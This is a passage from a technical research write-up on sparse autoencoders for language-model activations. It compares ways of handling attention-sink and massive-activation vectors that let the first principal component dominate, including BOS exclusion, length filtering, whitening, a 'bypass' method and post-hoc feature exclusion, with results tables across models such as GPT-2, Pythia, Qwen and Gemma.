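| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-160M | No | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

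In GPT-2, and in Llama with BOS, one token per passage accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance, so excluding that token is enough. The same is largely true of Gemma-2-2B with BOS, as long as the code finds the BOS token by its ID rather than its position in a padded array.

In the other rows, PC1's share $w$ understates how much variance the exclusion removes. The ratio $w/(1-w)$, which compares the variance along PC1 with all the remaining variance, shows the effect more clearly. In Llama without BOS, it falls from 56 to 10, a drop of more than 80%, but a ratio of 10 still gives PC1 a share of 91%. The ratio falls from 22 to 11 in Pythia-1.4B and from about 770 to 310 in Qwen. The first position is therefore a major source of PC1's variance in all these models, but later tokens with massive activations contribute enough to keep PC1 dominant.

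The two Llama rows show why the SAE's training data and the language model's input should be chosen separately. Without BOS in the input, later tokens also have massive activations, and dropping index zero does not remove them. Removing BOS would therefore make the problem worse in Llama. In Gemma-2-2B, it would reduce PC1's share to 9%, but the SAE would then be trained on activations from a model running without a token it normally receives.

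### Filtering by length

Qwen and Pythia need a rule that also covers later tokens. The simplest is to discard a vector if its distance from the mean exceeds some multiple of the median distance:

$$\|x - \bar{x}\| > c \cdot \operatorname{median}\|x - \bar{x}\|$$

Removing vectors much longer than the median works at any index, and on stored vectors that a pipeline has already shuffled. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng and others, 2026), a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, removed such vectors but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on its SAEs for Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens, so the long vectors there are clearly separate from the rest. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing.

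Filtering can make the reconstruction score look worse. For one of the layer-18 SAEs, total FVU rose from 0.225 on all tokens to 0.329 on the tokens left after filtering, while content FVU fell from 20.8 to 0.337. The unfiltered total looked better only because PC1 held 99.1% of the variance, which hid a large error in everything else.

The filter may remove little besides the first position in Qwen3-8B, since the test windows had 128 tokens and 0.8% is close to one token in 128. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of tokens have very long vectors, so a filter that works for one model may not work for another, even within the same family.

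### The price of exclusion

An SAE can fail badly on vectors excluded from its training data. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs after removing vectors more than ten times the median length, then applied them to every token. The table gives the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. Ordinary tokens are those whose vectors fall below the cutoff.

| Model | Training data | Total FVU, all tokens | Loss, all tokens | Content FVU, ordinary tokens |
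|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All vectors | 0.0043 | 4.11 | 0.136 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 3.53 | 5.32 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All vectors | 0.0091 | 3.20 | 0.229 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Filtered | 0.080 | 3.50 | 0.228 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All vectors | 0.044 | 3.04 | 0.198 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Filtered | 6.44 | 3.77 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All vectors | 0.0004 | 2.50 | 0.278 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Filtered | 0.315 | 2.87 | 0.343 |

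In GPT-2, the squared error of the filtered SAE is three and a half times the total variance, so always guessing the mean would be much better. The loss is 1.2 nats higher than with the standard SAE, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to 30% of its former value. About 70% of the error lies outside PC1, as calculated from PC1's share and the content FVU, so the failure to reproduce the long component explains only part of the error. The long vector probably also activates features for ordinary text very strongly, which adds their directions to the reconstruction.

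Dropping tokens by index seems to have a similar drawback. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs only on tokens after the first, but ranked the features using every position. Of the top 50 features, 40% recurred in another run, compared with 5.5% for standard SAEs and 70% for standard SAEs when the ranking left out the first prediction. The new SAEs' poor reconstruction of the first position, which they had never trained on, probably still affected their ranking.

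### Keeping the original vector at excluded tokens

The obvious remedy is to use the reconstruction only where the SAE had training data, and to pass the original activation through everywhere else:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_t & \text{if the training rule would keep token } t \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The language model's attention sink then stays intact. This should avoid most of the damage in the table, since the filtered SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens about as well as the standard ones in every model except Qwen. This is an inference from the errors on ordinary tokens, not a measured result.

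Leaving special tokens out of the evaluation does not have the same effect. *Gemma Scope* masks them when averaging its metrics, which is the right way to score an SAE that was never trained on them. But if a bad reconstruction replaced the BOS vector inside the model, the model's output at every later token that attends to BOS could get worse, and those tokens are still included in the average.

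The FVU must also exclude the passed-through tokens. Counting them as perfect reconstructions would give GPT-2's filtered SAE a total FVU of about 0.004 (99.6% of the variance explained), even though it leaves 13% of the content variance unexplained on the tokens it reconstructs.

However, the SAE has no features for the excluded tokens, so researchers cannot use it to study the sink. That may not matter much, because a lookup table can describe the first position exactly. With BOS, the table needs only one entry because the vector never changes. In GPT-2 without BOS, the vector at index zero depends only on the token there, so the table needs an entry for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This table would hold about 39 million numbers, eight times as many as an SAE with 3,072 features, but it requires no training.

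### Recalculating the mean

Exclusion has another complication, which can be derived from the published figures. SAE pipelines often subtract the mean activation before training. If that mean includes the massive activations, it lies some way from the ordinary vectors. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of tokens is displaced by $M$ along PC1. The mean then moves by $pM$, and the earlier formula for PC1's share $w$ gives the size of this shift relative to $\sigma$, the spread outside PC1:

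$$\left(\frac{pM}{\sigma}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The shift is about $0.7\sigma$ in GPT-2 and $4\sigma$ in Qwen-2.5-7B. It should make up 30% of the ordinary tokens' squared distance from the mean in GPT-2, and 94% in Qwen. Comparing total and content FVU on ordinary tokens gives 31% and 95%, close to these estimates.

In Qwen, even an ordinary vector has a large constant component along PC1 after centring. The SAE's bias could cancel it, but with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 20,000 steps, Adam can move each of its coordinates by only about 6. The offset is around 260 units and probably lies mostly in a few coordinates, so the SAE would have to use features to cancel the rest. This could explain why PC1-aligned features occupy 27 of the 64 active slots at ordinary Qwen tokens.

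It may also explain why filtering did not help in Qwen. If the filtered SAE kept the old mean, removing the long vectors left the offset in place. Anyone who excludes or filters tokens should therefore recalculate the mean from the remaining tokens.

### Rescaling the vectors

Multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't reduce the dominance of the first position. *Gemma Scope* scales its activations so that their average squared length is one, and *Llama Scope* so that their average length is the square root of the number of coordinates. Scaling makes it easier to reuse training settings across layers, but PC1's share of the variance stays the same. The sample configuration in SAELens uses `expected_average_only_in`, which, judging by its name, seems to be another scaling of this kind.

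Normalizing each vector separately, as Gao and colleagues do, changes the balance. Delisle and Tan tested a version that saves each vector's length and the average of its coordinates, then restores both after reconstruction. In GPT-2, the content error rose by 1% and the loss by 0.015 nats. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content error rose by 47%, from 0.323 to 0.474.

Restoring the length probably causes the problem in Qwen, because it magnifies any error on the longest vectors. Qwen's massive activations are displaced by about $220\sigma$, so a relative squared error of 0.0001 becomes nearly $5\sigma^2$. In GPT-2, where the displacement is about $47\sigma$, the same relative error becomes $0.2\sigma^2$.

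Whitening rescales directions instead of vectors. It divides the coordinate along each principal component by the square root of that component's variance $\lambda_i$, so that all the components count about equally. Delisle and Tan add a small constant to keep directions with almost no variance from being magnified too much:

$$y_i = \frac{v_i^\top (x - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

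In Qwen, this constant is about 300 times the average variance of the components after PC1. Whitening in this form therefore mainly shrinks PC1, whose share falls from 99.9% to roughly 10%, while most of the other components keep their sizes relative to one another. It reduced the content error in Qwen by 39%, but the total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. In GPT-2, it reduced the content error by less than 2% and slightly raised the loss.

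Whitening may still produce better features than these scores indicate. Delisle and Tan cite *Data whitening improves sparse autoencoder learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025), in which whitening improved classifiers built on a few SAE features but made reconstruction worse.

### Bypassing PC1

Delisle and Tan propose a more direct method, which they call *bypass*. They subtract the PC1 component from each centred vector, train the SAE on the rest, and add the original component back at the end. With $z$ as the activations of an SAE that receives $P_\perp(x - \bar{x})$ as its input, the reconstruction is

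$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

If PC1 is the horizontal axis and a centred vector is $(30, 5)$, the SAE receives only $(0, 5)$ and the 30 bypasses it unchanged. A group of features that produces the 30 by cancelling one another's vertical parts no longer reduces the error, so training no longer favours such tiles. The language model still receives the signal it needs for its attention sink. Unlike excluding the token, bypass lets the SAE represent the rest of the first-position vector.

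The next table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that recur in another run. The post-hoc column covers standard SAEs, with PC1-aligned features excluded from the ranking. The last two columns show how much bypass reduces the content error and the *splice cost*, which is the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Model | Standard | Post-hoc | Bypass | Content error, reduction | Splice cost, reduction |
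|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |

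In the six models where the most important features had been less reproducible than average, bypassing PC1 raised their reproducibility rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. There was little room for improvement in the Gemma models. Removing more principal components made no consistent difference in Pythia-160M, where the rate was 86% after removing one and 84% after removing fifty. Bypass is unnecessary where PC1 is weak, as at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11% of the variance. The rate there was 96% without bypass and 92% with it.

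The improvement in reconstruction is less impressive outside Qwen. Bypass also uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, on top of the 64 active features. With 63 active features to offset this, it kept 68% to 80% of the gain in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99% in Qwen. Splicing in the bypass SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss by less than splicing in the standard SAE's, but this result comes from one SAE of each kind on 256 passages. In a separate comparison of three seeds on 64 passages, the loss was the same to four decimal places (4.1144) with standard and bypass SAEs. The gain for GPT-2's predictions is therefore uncertain, but the one for Qwen is not.

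Bypass does not make the whole dictionary more reproducible. In GPT-2, 47% of all features recurred before bypass and 44% after. Bypass also leaves most positional information in place, since GPT-2's vectors still predict position well without PC1. A position-zero feature could survive too, because the first-position vectors may differ from the rest in other directions. But such features no longer determine the importance ranking. In bypass SAEs for GPT-2, leaving the first prediction out of the ranking changes the rate only from 65.4% to 65.7%.

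### Excluding features after training

The post-hoc column comes from a method that takes much less compute. It leaves the SAE unchanged and removes from the ranking any feature with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01. This excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features in use and makes the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass does.

The remaining features matter less individually. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 raises the loss by 0.097 nats on average, compared with 0.013 for the new top 50 and 0.014 for the top 50 under bypass. Much of the original increase came from breaking cancellations between tiles, so the lower figures probably better reflect how much the model relies on a single feature.

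This method changes only which features a researcher looks at. The tiles still take up space in the dictionary and nearly all the active slots at tokens with massive activations, and the reconstruction error does not change. That is a real disadvantage for Qwen, where bypass cuts the content error by a third. Retraining the SAE helps much less for GPT-2 and Pythia.

### Are the features more useful?

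More reproducible features are not necessarily easier to understand. Delisle and Tan repeated their test of automatic explanations, in which guessing scores 0.5, on the 100 most important features of the bypass SAEs. They also ran a harder version, in which the inactive examples were places where a feature with a similar direction fires. Each cell gives the standard SAE's score, then the bypass SAE's.

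| Model | Explainer | Random inactive examples | Harder inactive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470, 0.727 | 0.411, 0.633 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665, 0.715 | 0.629, 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen | 0.521, 0.722 | 0.509, 0.629 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral | 0.586, 0.699 | 0.625, 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 0.835, 0.742 | 0.780, 0.599 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral | 0.831, 0.733 | 0.779, 0.581 |

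With random inactive examples, bypass improves the scores in GPT-2, all three Pythia models tested and Qwen-2.5-7B. With the harder examples and Mistral as the explainer, the improvement disappears in GPT-2 and Qwen. The scores fall in Llama, where features for the BOS token had been easy to describe. In GPT-2, with Qwen as the explainer, randomly chosen features score about the same before bypass (0.753) and after it (0.757), which suggests that bypass mostly changes which features rank at the top.

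The effect on classification is negligible. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE features to identify sentiment, news topics and emotions in four datasets, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. PC1 contributes little to these tasks. In GPT-2, a classifier that uses the full activation vector is 80.0% accurate with or without PC1, compared with 38.2% for PC1 alone. Delisle and Tan also selected the features by how well they predict the labels, so a tile that ranks high by ablation has no advantage.

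The grammar test gives clearer evidence that a better ranking helps. It copies feature activations between sentences to switch the model between "is" and "are". Delisle and Tan ran two versions, one that edits the original activation and one that edits the SAE's reconstruction, with slightly different rules for choosing features. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Original: standard | Original: post-hoc | Original: bypass | Reconstruction: standard | Reconstruction: post-hoc | Reconstruction: bypass |
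|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 0 | 34.3 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 17.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 75.1 |

Some of the low rates come from edits that are too weak. Doubling the change to the original activation raises post-hoc success from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 and from 4% to 47% in Qwen, while success with the standard ranking stays below 1% in both. The post-hoc features also have similar effects across training runs. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's chosen features with their closest matches from another SAE, success fell only from 9.05% to 8.85%.

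Post-hoc exclusion does about as well as bypass here, and better in Qwen, so a researcher who only needs features for an experiment like this can keep an existing SAE. The benefit may not extend to harder tasks. In a test where the model must identify which of two people is the indirect object of a sentence, no ranking achieved a success rate above 12.3% in GPT-2 or 3.3% in the other models.

### What released SAEs do

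Delisle and Tan also measured how much PC1 distorts the scores of public SAEs, using the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio close to one means PC1 barely distorts the score.

| SAEs for | Treatment of long or first-position vectors | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Leave out BOS and end-of-text tokens | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Leave out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens | 1.04 to 1.56 |
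| Gemma 3 1B | Leave out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens | 1.35 to 2.20 |
| GPT-2 | Normalize each vector | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | None in this evaluation | 4 to 220 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered at five times the median | Remove very long vectors | 1.03 to 1.09 |

The Gemma 3 SAEs are from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. Their median ratio of 2.1 implies that PC1 still holds about half of the variance after special tokens are excluded. The highest ratio for Gemma 2 is in the middle layer of the 9B model and implies that PC1 holds 36% of the variance there. Excluding BOS is therefore not always enough, even in models where it removes most of the problem.

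These ratios reflect the activations in the evaluation more than the quality of the SAEs. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, four SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels all have a ratio of 1.246, although their total FVU ranges from 0.177 to 0.245. The ratios also don't measure how many first-position features an SAE has. The GPT-2 SAEs have a ratio of 1.03 because of normalization, yet Gao and colleagues still found a first-token feature in them.

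Published scores also use different definitions. The explained variance in *Llama Scope* divides the squared error by the squared length of the vectors, not by their variance, so it is not directly comparable with one minus FVU.

### Which remedy suits which model

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best choice is to keep BOS in the input, leave its vector out of the SAE's training data, and pass it through unchanged when using the SAE. This removes nearly all of PC1's dominance and needs no new training method. For Gemma 2, one can take the same approach and then check how much variance PC1 still explains at the chosen layer.

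GPT-2 is normally run without a BOS token, so a researcher should drop the activation at index zero before shuffling and recalculate the mean without it. If the SAE also has to work at the first position, it is safer to bypass the SAE with only part of that position's vector, because the SAE still trains on the rest.

In Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping index zero leaves too many massive activations. A length filter with a new mean could work for ordinary tokens, but the only direct test of filtering in Qwen-2.5-7B gave worse results than the standard SAE. The evidence for bypass is stronger in both families, and whitening does about as well as bypass in Qwen.

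If retraining an existing SAE would take too much compute, post-hoc exclusion is an option that takes almost no compute, since it needs only an estimate of PC1 from the same layer. In a model like GPT-2, where PC1 comes almost entirely from the first position, leaving that position's prediction out of the ranking works nearly as well.

These methods can hinder the study of attention sinks. Exclusion, filtering and bypass keep at least part of the sink's signal out of the SAE, and post-hoc exclusion removes the features that carry this signal from the ranking. An L1 penalty is more suitable because it makes the important features more reproducible without removing the signal.
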